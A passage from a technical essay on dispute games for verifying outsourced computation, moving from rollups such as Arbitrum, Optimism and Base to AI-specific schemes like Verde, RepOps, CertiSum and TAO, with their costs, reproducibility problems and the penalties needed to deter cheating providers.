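A larger deposit doesn't reduce this rate unless the challenger's reward grows with it. Less frequent checks are enough to deter a provider with more to lose, so challengers check less often. Arbitrum's documentation cites a more detailed analysis with a similar result: without a reward for checking, there is no equilibrium in which everyone follows a fixed strategy.

Truebit plants errors in some answers so that people have a reason to check them. Teutsch and Reitwießner, who designed it, considered paying people to check, but a checker could take the money without looking. A bounty for errors works only if there are errors to find. The provider therefore prepares a correct and an incorrect answer, and for about one task in a thousand, chosen at random, it must publish the incorrect one. Whoever catches the planted error wins a jackpot. Since a checker finds one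 about once every thousand tasks, the jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of a check.

Clients pay for the jackpots through a tax on each task. Teutsch and Reitwießner roughly estimated the tax at 5 to 50 times the cost of running the computation once, and expected to find the right rate by experiment. Even the low end of that range is more than a client would pay to hire a second provider.

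Jackpots also attract fraud. If the deposit were 10 ETH and the expected jackpot 1,000 ETH, one person could post a wrong answer under one name, catch it under another, and make 990 ETH. Deposits must be larger than the expected jackpot to prevent this. The payout shrinks steeply as more people claim it, which discourages people from claiming it under many names.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the jackpots and returns to duplicate work. Several chosen providers must each submit an answer, so none of them can earn anything by staying idle. If their answers differ, a dispute game starts, and outsiders may still challenge an answer. This is close to Canetti and colleagues' original setting and has the same overhead.

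Random audits would test the checkers instead. Occasionally, a checker would have to answer a question that requires re-running the computation, and would earn a reward for answering. Arbitrum's documentation mentions such "attention challenges" as a possible addition to BoLD. They look cheaper than planted errors because nobody has to publish a false result. But BoLD launched without them, so there is no record of how well they work there.

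The rewards now in use mostly go to people who fight disputes rather than people who check results. Arbitrum plans to give honest defenders 1% of the attacker's confiscated deposits and to refund their transaction fees. It keeps the share small so that defenders don't waste resources racing each other to make every move. There is also a yearly fee for the party currently posting results, in line with the 3% to 4% that people earn by helping to run Ethereum, but no reward for those who only watch.

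On OP Mainnet the winner takes the loser's whole deposit, which is a stronger incentive but easier to abuse. An attacker can challenge its own false state under another name and win its deposit back, leaving honest challengers with nothing. *Hollow Victory* (2025) studies how malicious providers exploit challengers' incentives in these games.

Arbitrum acknowledges that BoLD doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma. It relies on people having other reasons to check. People with money on the chain want to protect it, and every Arbitrum node checks posted results by default. Anyone who runs a node for their own purposes has to execute the transactions anyway, so checking adds almost no work. This would not carry over to AI, because nobody has a reason of their own to re-run a stranger's prompt through a model with 405 billion parameters. Someone would have to pay for the checking.

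Nobody seems to publish a count of real disputes, so it's hard to say how often they happen. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected participants to need the game rarely, if at all. The billions of dollars held in rollups are therefore some evidence that these arrangements keep providers honest, but much weaker evidence that the games would withstand a determined attacker. Reputation may also explain part of the good behaviour, because until 2025 only approved parties could post or challenge results on Arbitrum.

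### One proof instead of seventy moves

Some newer designs keep the challenge window but drop the bisection. In Kailua and OP Succinct Lite, both made for chains that use Optimism's software, a provider still posts its result with a deposit. If someone disputes the result, a single succinct proof of the disputed computation settles the dispute. This proof is costly, but nobody has to pay for it unless a result is challenged.

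Replacing about 70 moves with one proof leaves no midpoints to falsify and no series of deadlines to stretch out. Deposits also don't have to grow with each level. A challenger must still deposit enough to cover the cost of a proof, or an attacker could bankrupt an honest provider by challenging everything it posts. Users also have to accept the stronger cryptographic assumptions of most SNARKs.

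The change does little for the verifier's dilemma, since someone still has to notice a false result. It doesn't remove the need for a long window either, because an attacker who can censor Ethereum for a week can block one transaction as easily as 35. For AI models, the time it takes to produce the proof would also count towards D.

Of the three large rollups, Base has gone furthest in this direction. Base says it left Optimism's interactive game because every withdrawal took at least seven days and a false state could become final if challengers ran out of money to dispute it. Its new system, Azul, combines succinct proofs with trusted hardware and went live on 26 May 2026, according to L2BEAT.

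In Base's description of the new process, a program runs inside an Amazon Nitro Enclave, a sealed-off part of a cloud server. The program re-executes a stretch of blocks and signs the result. The provider checks the result against its own copy of the chain and posts the result to Ethereum. Anyone may then produce a succinct proof supporting or disputing the posted result. The Defiant reports that either the signature or the succinct proof can be enough to make a result final, but the wait can fall to one day if both agree.

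Base can shorten the window because it no longer relies only on the absence of objections. When both checks support a result, a false state could get through only if the hardware and the proof system both failed. Azul still falls short of full validity proofs, where every result comes with a succinct proof and nobody has to watch for errors. In *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1*, Succinct, which supplies the proof software, calls Azul an intermediate step towards that. The new system has had at least one interruption, on 8 and 9 October 2026, when no new state reached Ethereum for more than 23 hours, according to L2BEAT. The usual interval is about 48 minutes.

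Arbitrum One still uses BoLD. OP Mainnet kept its interactive game when it upgraded its contracts on 24 September 2026, but Value the Markets' *Optimism Partners with Succinct for Enhanced Ethereum Transaction Verifications* describes a plan to move OP Mainnet to validity proofs. On 3 December 2026 Optimism released software for settling disputes with succinct proofs. The release doesn't establish any change to withdrawals from OP Mainnet, according to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026).

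## Verde, a dispute game for training and inference

Verde is a dispute game that Arun and colleagues designed for neural networks. Its disputes end at a single operation on large arrays of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication, while rollup disputes end at one instruction of a simulated processor. Most of the designers work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized AI infrastructure.

The client gives two or more providers the same job, specifying the network's structure, its starting weights, the training data and settings such as the batch size. If the results match, the client accepts them. Otherwise, the referee looks for the first training step where the providers diverged, then for the first operation in that step on which they disagree. As in the original game, the client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest.

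### Finding the training step

A training step runs the model on a batch of data, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights using a rule called the optimizer. Between steps, the state consists of the weights and the optimizer's running values. A checkpoint is a saved copy of this state.

If both providers hashed their state after every step, the referee could compare their lists of hashes, but hashing a large model takes time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the state of Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing every step of an 8,000-step training run would take about 33 hours.

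Providers therefore save only N checkpoints during training. If there is a dispute, each provider sends the referee the hashes of its N checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. Both providers then re-run the stretch before that checkpoint and save N more checkpoints within it. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step. Bisection would need fewer hashes but more rounds, and sending all the hashes at once is quicker when N is below 100.

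With N = 20 and 8,000 steps, the checkpoints are 400 steps apart at first, then 20, then 1. Each provider re-runs 400 steps, then 20, then the disputed step itself. That makes 421 steps, or about 5.3% of the original run. In general, the fraction of the run that each provider repeats is

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100.

A larger N requires more storage, because a provider can only restart from a checkpoint it has kept. Llama-8B's weights take up 32 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so 20 copies need 640 gigabytes and 100 copies need 3.2 terabytes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two more numbers for each weight, so complete checkpoints would take three times as much space. Going from 20 to 100 complete checkpoints would take an extra 7.7 terabytes, and would save about 4% of a training run only if a dispute arose. If disputes are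 rare, 20 seems the better choice.

In inference (running a trained model), each step is one pass through the network, which produces one token. The same search finds the first token whose computation the providers disagree about.

### Finding the operation

Verde then narrows the dispute further, because re-running the disputed step would require the referee to download a checkpoint of many gigabytes and have enough memory to train the model.

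A neural network can be drawn as a computation graph, where each node is an operation and each arrow carries an array of numbers, called a tensor, from one operation to the next. Arun and colleagues extend the graph to cover the whole training step, including the backward pass and the weight updates. They list the nodes in an order that puts every operation after the ones that feed it. For each node, the provider writes a record that contains:

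- the nodes it takes inputs from and the nodes it sends outputs to
- the operation and its settings
- a hash of each input tensor and each output tensor

The checkpoint hash from the earlier search is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a provider can't switch to different records between the two searches. When the provider sends the list of record hashes for the disputed step, the referee recomputes the root and compares it with the one the provider sent before.

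The referee then finds the first record hash on which the two lists differ and asks both providers for the full record. What it does next depends on which part of the records differs:

1. **The graph structure.** One provider may have left out a layer or used a different operation. The referee knows the model the client ordered, so it can see which record is right without computing anything.
2. **An input hash.** If the input is a weight or an optimizer value from the start of the step, each provider must prove with a Merkle path that its version belongs to the checkpoint they both accepted. Only the honest one can. If the input comes from an earlier operation, the referee opens the record of that operation. The providers agree on that record, because it comes before the first difference, so the referee only has to see which provider's input hash appears among its outputs.
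3. **An output hash.** Here the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but claim different results. The referee gets the input tensors from them, runs the operation and checks whose output is correct.

The referee has to do some of the model's arithmetic only if the providers dispute an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the text. The referee can split it into products of a matrix and a single vector, each needing a few dozen megabytes of memory. If that is still too much, the providers can break the operation into smaller ones and continue the search.

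### Making every machine add in the same order

The referee's verdict is only fair if honest machines produce identical bits. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps (Reproducible Operators), a library of kernels, the programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. Its method is easiest to see in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's running time. To multiply matrices A and B, RepOps does the following:

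```
for each row i of A:              (any order)
    for each column j of B:       (any order)
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., K:  (always this order)
            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many of them at once without affecting the result. Rounding makes the order matter only in the innermost loop, which adds up the products for one entry. RepOps always adds these products in the same order instead of splitting the sum among several threads.

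This gives up some parallelism, which matters less for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces 16.8 million separate sums, enough to keep the GPU busy, but multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices produces only 65,536. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps took about 200% longer than standard software at the smaller size. For large matrices, it took about 35% longer on an NVIDIA T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 30%, which doesn't match these measurements.

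RepOps builds on an earlier Microsoft library, RepDL. As *RepDL* (2025) explains, that library also fixes the order of additions and makes sure that functions such as exponentials and logarithms round correctly on every machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe further differences between chips that RepOps now removes:

- A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Compilers choose differently for different chips, so RepOps imposes one choice.
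- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps makes them all use zero.
- The same seed produces different random numbers on different chips. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so it doesn't matter how the chip divides the work.

These choices are arbitrary, but everyone has to make the same ones. Donaghy and colleagues round twice when computing a × b + c, but the kernels described in Gensyn's *Internals*, the documentation for the company's current inference software, round once. Someone who checked a result with the wrong version could mistakenly conclude that the provider had cheated.

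### What Verde costs

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, which ran NVIDIA's optimized kernels. Both used 32-bit arithmetic. An overhead of 58% in the table means the job took 1.58 times as long with RepOps.

| Model | GPU | Inference overhead | Training overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
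| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

DistilBERT does badly because its matrices are small and it uses several operations that Arun and colleagues hadn't optimized. Llama-1B does badly on the T4, which has less memory and moves data more slowly. The figure for training Llama-8B covers only LoRA, a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, because full training at 32 bits didn't fit on any of the GPUs.

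The client also has to pay a second provider, and both providers run the slower kernels. In the best case, Llama-1B inference on an A100, the total is 2 × 1.58, or about 3.2 times the cost of one ordinary run. For training the same model on T4s, the total would be about 9.5 times. Arun and colleagues compare this with succinct proofs, which they estimated in 2025 to cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation.

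The comparison with 32-bit PyTorch understates how much RepOps slows computation, because most developers train and run large models at 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, mostly with 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. If a second provider repeated the whole run at the same speed, the two runs together would take 10 to 14 times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

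Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes two ways to reduce the second provider's work. For inference, the second provider can check a finished reply instead of writing its own. A model writes a reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A checker already has all the tokens, so it can process them in a single pass to see whether the model would have chosen each one. This works only if the kernels produce exactly the same bits whether they process the text all at once or one token at a time.

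For training, the second provider can re-run one randomly chosen stretch between two checkpoints. This takes much less computation but gives up the guarantee. If a run has 100 stretches and the first provider falsifies one, it has a 99% chance of going undetected. To deter this, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times the gain from cheating.

In the original paper, RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic, because fewer chips follow a common standard at 16 bits. Each provider also had to run the job on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues left a referee for Ethereum to future work. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so a contract would have to imitate it with integers to check even one operation. The client can avoid this problem by acting as the referee.

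### Other ways to get the same bits

Fixing the order of additions is less useful at very low precision. Rhyner and colleagues point out that chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently in low-precision matrix multiplication, so two chips can add in the same order and still produce different results. Their system, CertiSum, instead looks for sums that need no rounding.

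CertiSum works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits. The products in any one sum are all whole multiples of some small unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, a 32-bit floating-point number can hold every partial total exactly. Nothing gets rounded, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This condition held for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results when Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B. CertiSum checks the condition as it runs, with little extra computation. It uses slower, exact kernels for results that fail the check and for some operations that would rarely pass it.

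Over 200 training steps, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced exactly the same bits. On the larger inputs tested, a training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training, but less time than 16-bit training on the same chips. A dispute game only needs matching bits, so it could use kernels like these instead of RepOps. The runs were short and used models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, so it's too early to say how well the method works over a full training run.

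Companies that serve language models have the more modest goal of getting the same reply each time from the same system. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in replies to changing batch sizes. Batch size affects how a server's kernels split up their sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The company wrote batch-invariant kernels, which split the sums the same way for every batch size. With these, a model gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Rhyner and colleagues put the running time at 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary kernels.

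That slowdown can affect users who didn't ask for reproducible replies. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a reproducible reply, but all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead writes the reply with fast kernels, checks it with reproducible ones, and goes back to correct any difference. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to a fixed size so that fast kernels always split it the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and reports minimal loss of speed in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

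These methods can still miss some sources of variation. *Vosti* (2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, under different batch sizes and different ways of processing and reusing prompts. Both programs sometimes produced different numbers for the same request. The tests also compared reading a text in one go with generating it token by token, a comparison that Gensyn's single-pass check relies on. The problem is largely open for image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no comparable fix tested on text-to-image models.

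Even a perfect batch-invariant kernel wouldn't make different manufacturers' chips produce identical results. A client could hire two providers with the same chips and software and referee the dispute on a matching machine or an emulator like the one Cankaya wrote. That would avoid most of RepOps' overhead, but leave fewer providers to choose from and make it more likely that both had the same fault.

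### What Gensyn runs in 2026

Gensyn says it has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for having AI models evaluate answers. For Judge, Gensyn had to solve a problem the original paper didn't address. A compiler splits some operations and merges others so that the model runs efficiently, but the dispute game has to refer to operations in the client's original graph. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a compiler that labels every operation with the original node it came from. For example, if one node becomes a transposition, a multiplication and an addition, all three carry the same label.

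Judge's first use was a game in which models from RL Swarm, another Gensyn project, bet on the answers to reasoning problems. According to Gensyn's *Welcome* page, the company no longer actively maintains RL Swarm, and no official swarms are running. Gensyn's accounts of Judge don't include the number of disputes Verde has settled, so they are weak evidence that the dispute game works in practice.

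Gensyn's main tool for checking inference is now REE, a software package described in *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*. It runs open-weight language models with RepOps kernels on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Gensyn's *Supported Models* lists models with 125 million to 72 billion parameters, the largest of which must be split across several GPUs. The 2025 software was 32-bit and ran on only one GPU. Version 0.8.0, current in November 2026, also has an experimental mode for quantized models, but only on NVIDIA's H100. REE's April release covered only inference, so OPEN-1B is the better evidence that RepOps can handle training on many GPUs.

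It is hard to tell how much REE slows a model down. Gensyn reported in its release notes for 20 April 2026 that the overhead of reproducible mode had fallen by a factor of three, but didn't give the original overhead. The documentation describes that mode as slightly slower than the others.

Each run produces a receipt with hashes of the model version, the prompt, the settings and the reply. REE's "validate" command tests only whether the receipt's hashes match its contents, so a provider could invent a reply, compute matching hashes and pass. The "verify" command runs the whole model again and compares the replies. This catches a false reply, but it takes as much hardware as the original run, and the client in a dispute game is supposed to need much less.

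Checkers also have to use the right version of REE, because a receipt from an older version may fail under a newer one if a change to a kernel altered the last bits of its results. Although the scripts are open source, the compiler and kernels are proprietary, so outsiders can't fully inspect the software they rely on to check a result.

Gensyn uses REE in Delphi, a platform where people bet on future events and an AI model settles the bets. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that Delphi runs on a blockchain built with Optimism's software. The creator of each market chooses the model in advance, either a hosted model such as Gemini 3, whose answer nobody else can reproduce, or an open-weight model that runs in REE and produces a receipt.

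Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that anyone can check such a receipt by re-running the model. The check uses Verde's reproducible kernels but not its dispute game, since no weak referee narrows the disagreement to one operation. A bettor without suitable hardware must rely on someone else to re-run the model.

A matching re-run also doesn't show that the market was settled correctly. In Gensyn's example, the question is whether the price of oil will exceed $120. The market's creator looks up the price, $107, and types it into the prompt, and the model answers no. If the creator had typed $127, the model would probably have answered yes, and everyone who re-ran it would have got the same wrong answer.

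## TAO, a dispute game that tolerates rounding differences

TAO, which Yao and colleagues presented at the EuroSys conference in 2026, allows the results of honest machines to differ slightly, whereas Verde makes them identical to the last bit but slows the runs. With TAO, the provider uses the ordinary kernels for its GPU, and a challenger can re-run the job on a different kind of GPU. A result counts as correct if the output of every operation is close enough to its output in a re-run.

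Yao and colleagues measure how much results differ between honest machines and treat any larger difference as suspect. But *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that checks replies by re-running the model, warns that a random difference of even one bit would make it hard to tell honest disagreements from dishonest ones.

### From a posted result to a verdict

The protocol has four phases:

1. Setup. The model's owner lists the model's operations in a fixed order and publishes two Merkle roots, one for the weights and one for the list. The owner also publishes error limits for each operation.
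2. Execution. The provider runs the model and posts a hash covering both roots, the input, the output, the GPU type, the software versions and the length of the challenge window. If nobody objects in time, the result is final.
3. Search. A challenger whose own result differs by more than the limits allow opens a dispute, which freezes the provider's deposit. The two sides then narrow the disagreement to one operation.
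4. Verdict. The referee or a committee decides whether the provider's output for that operation is acceptable, and the loser pays a penalty.

The referee records the hashes, enforces deadlines and holds the deposits. A trusted server could do this, but Yao and colleagues used contracts on an Ethereum test network.

In each round of the search, the provider divides the disputed stretch of the list into N consecutive slices. It commits to the tensors that enter and leave each slice, and proves with Merkle paths that the slice's weights and operations belong to the model. The challenger re-runs the slices in order and names the first one whose output breaks the limits. By naming it, the challenger accepts the provider's values for everything earlier, including that slice's inputs. The provider then divides that slice in the next round.

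Suppose a model has 1,728 operations, N is 12, and the provider falsified operation 1,000. In the first round, each slice contains 144 operations, and the challenger names the seventh, operations 865 to 1,008. In the second round it names operations 997 to 1,008, and in the third it names operation 1,000. A search that compared hashes would probably have ended at a much earlier operation, the first one where the two GPUs rounded differently.

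The rule for choosing a slice has to be precise, or two honest challengers could choose different ones. For each tensor that a slice outputs, the challenger computes the absolute difference between its own value and the provider's for every element. It then finds the values of these differences at fixed percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and does the same for the relative differences. The slice fails if any of these values exceeds the published limit for that operation and percentile.

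Limits for individual elements wouldn't work because a tensor's size depends on the length of the prompt. A single limit on the largest difference would let a provider shift every element by nearly that amount. Such a shift would show up in the lower percentiles, because most differences are much smaller than the largest one when the provider is honest.

### Two kinds of limit

To set the limits used in the search, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and compared each operation's output across four NVIDIA GPUs (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For each percentile, they took the largest difference between any two GPUs on any input, then tripled it as a safety margin. The estimates barely moved as they added inputs, but that test tracked medians, while the limits depend on maximums, which usually take longer to settle.

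The other kind of limit comes from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Under the standard, a computer that adds two numbers gets the exact sum multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. Adding n numbers one after another takes n − 1 additions, and the errors can compound to at most

γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

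For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this bound is about 0.024. It covers the worst case, in which every rounding error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the total error stays within about 4u√(n − 1) times the same sum, or 0.0015 in this example, with probability at least 99.93%. Yao and colleagues use this tighter, probabilistic bound. They derive similar bounds for 35 other common operations. Each bound covers only the rounding inside one operation, because bounds carried through a whole network would be too loose to use.

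An operation can have millions of output elements, and under this check the provider loses if even one of them breaks the bound. A 99.93% guarantee for each element therefore isn't enough to protect an honest provider, who also relies on real rounding errors being much smaller than the theoretical bounds. In the two language models tested, the measured errors were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

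### The final check

Once the search has isolated one operation, the challenger recomputes it and checks whether any element of the provider's output differs from its own by more than the theoretical bound. If one does, the challenger can demand that the provider prove to the referee that its output is within that bound of a reference calculation, which a cheating provider can't do. The proof covers only that operation, and no vote is needed.

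If the output is within the theoretical bound but outside the measured limits, a committee decides. Its members re-run the operation on their own machines, compare the results using the measured limits, and vote. This check is much stricter, but it requires most of the committee to be honest.

Yao and colleagues expect crude cheating, such as running a smaller model, to fall far outside the theoretical bound. If they are right, the committee is needed only against a provider that manipulates the computation carefully enough to stay within that bound.

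### What TAO costs

The tests covered two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1-5). The table shows the resources a dispute uses with N = 2. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a forward pass is one run of the model.

| Model | Rounds | Gas per dispute | Challenger's computation, in forward passes |
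|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.50 to 1.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.51 to 1.05 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 2.07 million | 0.39 to 1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 2.16 million | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The last column doesn't include the run in which the challenger discovered the error, so a successful challenge takes about 1.4 to 2.2 forward passes in total. The total varies because some slices contain much heavier operations than others. A larger N reduces the number of rounds, which for BERT-large fell from about 11 to about 3 at N = 12. Yao and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 12.

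The tests on Qwen3-8B covered the prediction of a single token. In a dispute over a long reply, the two sides would first have to find the earliest token they disagree on, as in Verde.

A simple payment on Ethereum takes 21,000 gas. A dispute takes about as much gas as 100 such payments, and posting a result takes about 226,000 gas, or 11 payments, even if nobody disputes it. That is a lot for one chatbot reply, so a trusted server would probably be a better referee for such small jobs.

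When there is no dispute, TAO adds almost nothing to the running time. Yao and colleagues measured an increase of 0.3% for Qwen3-8B, caused by software settings that make a GPU repeat its own results. But as with RepOps, the baseline is 32-bit arithmetic. According to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit inference takes twice as much time and memory as the 16-bit inference that most providers use, so switching to TAO as tested would roughly double both for those providers.

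It isn't clear whether TAO would be safe at 16 bits. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) tested a related scheme that re-runs blocks of layers inside trusted hardware. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, ordinary rounding errors were often as large as the changes an attacker needed to make, so no limit on error size could reliably tell the two apart. They concluded that 32 bits should be the minimum for checking inference.

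Checking one operation at a time gives rounding errors less room to build up. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) checked single operations in five models running at 4 to 16 bits, and none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic failed. This is encouraging for honest providers, but it is weaker evidence about a provider that tailors its errors to stay within the limits, because the cheating Song tested was mostly cruder, such as quantizing the weights or skipping layers.

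### Attacks that stay within the limits

Yao and colleagues also simulated an attack by a dishonest provider that knows the model, the input and all the limits. The attack adds small errors to the outputs of many operations to try to make the model choose a target token or label instead of the original one. At each step, it calculates which changes would bring the target closest to being chosen, makes them, and trims any error that exceeds the limits.

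| Limits the attack had to respect | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The ranges cover five groups of targets, from the closest to winning to the furthest away. The measured limits stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. They still stopped every attack when Yao and colleagues tripled them. The bottom row shows the reason for choosing the probabilistic bound. The worst-case bound can't reject an honest provider, but it leaves an attacker far too much room to alter the computation.

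These tests probably understate the risk for language models because of how Yao and colleagues chose the targets. They ranked the possible tokens by how far each one's score, or logit, was below the winner's, divided the ranking into five equal groups, and picked a target at random from each. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest group contains about 30,000, and the attack would almost never have targeted the runner-up.

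In that closest group, attacks within the measured limits narrowed the gap by 0.77 on average, or 4.2%, which implies a typical gap of about 18. The gap to the runner-up is often much smaller. A gap of 0.77 separates a token with a probability of 50% from one with 23%, and in Yuan and colleagues' example, where rounding swapped "know" and "have", the gap was 0.12. If attackers could move the runner-up as far as these random targets, they could often change the chosen token without breaking any limit. The runner-up may be harder to move relative to the winner, because similar tokens tend to rise and fall together, but the published results don't show whether it is.

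*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) found that one changed token often sends the rest of the reply in another direction. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much choice this leaves a provider. A checker runs the model over a finished reply using the provider's random seed. More than 98% of tokens matched what the checker would have chosen, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible options. A 500-token reply would therefore have up to ten open choices, and with two options each, the provider could pick from about a thousand replies. Many would differ only in wording, but a provider that wanted a particular answer could search among them for it.

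Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule in advance for choosing between nearly tied tokens, for example by hashing data that the provider has already committed to. This would take the choice away from the provider in a clear tie. But the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a tie, and a provider could nudge the gap between two tokens' scores across it.

Near-ties also occur inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. When Song replaced one of the experts used for a single token with another, the check caught only 11.5% of swaps in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 38% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. None of the four models used to test TAO has experts.

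### How large the penalty must be

TAO deters cheating with a penalty, which the provider pays out of its deposit. The minimum penalty depends on:

- R, the fee for the job
- C, the cost of running the agreed model
- C′, the cost of the cheaper run a cheating provider would substitute
- d, the probability that a cheating provider is caught and pays the penalty
- e, the probability that an honest provider pays it by mistake
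- S, the penalty

An honest provider earns R − C − eS on average, and a cheating one earns R − C′ − dS. Honesty pays better if

R − C − eS > R − C′ − dS

The fee cancels out, which leaves (d − e)S > C − C′. If d is greater than e, dividing by d − e gives

S > (C − C′) / (d − e)

Suppose cheating saves a provider 90% of the cost of a run, the provider gets caught 5% of the time, and there are no false positives. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.9 / 0.05, or 18 times the cost of a run. If the provider got caught only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 90 times the cost of a run.

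False positives raise the minimum penalty and make honest work less profitable. If 1% of honest jobs were penalized, S would have to exceed 22.5 runs in the first example. An honest provider would then lose more than 0.225 of a run per job on average, so it would need a fee of more than 1.225 times its costs to make a profit.

d depends on how many results someone checks. Volunteers can challenge any result, and the referee also orders random audits, which users pay for through their fees. If the two together cover 5% of results and the checks miss one fraud in a thousand, d is 4.995%. The audits matter because volunteers stop checking when cheating is rare (the verifier's dilemma). The penalty S also has to be large enough to reward a successful challenger. If a challenge costs as much as two runs and the challenger gets half the penalty, the challenger profits only when S is more than the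 cost of four runs, so the 18-run condition is stricter in this example.

The inequality covers only cheating to save on computation. Yao and colleagues argue that careful manipulation doesn't pay because finding suitable errors costs far more than the fee. But a provider may gain more than the fee from a false answer, for instance if the answer settles a bet. If that gain is B, the same reasoning gives S > (C − C′ + B) / (d − e). If B is $1,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty would have to be about $20,000. If the manipulation stays within the limits, d is zero and no penalty can deter it.

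The calculation also assumes that the penalty stays the same from job to job. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies services where one deposit covers many jobs and each detected fraud costs the provider a share of what is left. If the share is 20%, three penalties reduce the deposit, and therefore the next penalty, to 51% of the original, while cheating saves as much as before. A provider can then profit from cheating every time even though the inequality held at the start. Shang, Yu and Chen calculate that this would raise profits by about 1.5% to 8% in three existing designs, including EigenAI. Taking the whole deposit after the first detected fraud would prevent this. With a fixed penalty, as in TAO, the referee would have to make the provider top up its deposit before it takes another job.

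### The committee, the calibration and the weights

An ordinary dispute game protects an honest party even if everyone else is dishonest, which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues count among its main strengths. TAO loses this protection whenever a dispute goes to the committee, because a dishonest majority of its members can clear a cheating provider or convict an honest one.

Drawing the members at random helps if most of the pool is honest. If 30% of the pool colludes, a committee of 11 has a dishonest majority about 8% of the time. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) proves that this probability falls exponentially as the committee grows, and its formula gives at most about 0.03% for 101 members. Re-running one operation takes little compute, so a committee of that size may be practical.

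Random selection doesn't prevent bribery after the draw. *Accord* (2026), a design for voting juries on the Solana blockchain, notes that a juror can give a briber cryptographic proof of its vote. The briber would have to pay a majority of the jurors enough to cover the reward and the penalty each of them risks. In TAO's incentive model, committee members face no penalty for a wrong vote, so bribes could be cheaper. In random audits, members receive a fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict it. Unless the two amounts are equal, members have a financial reason to prefer one verdict.

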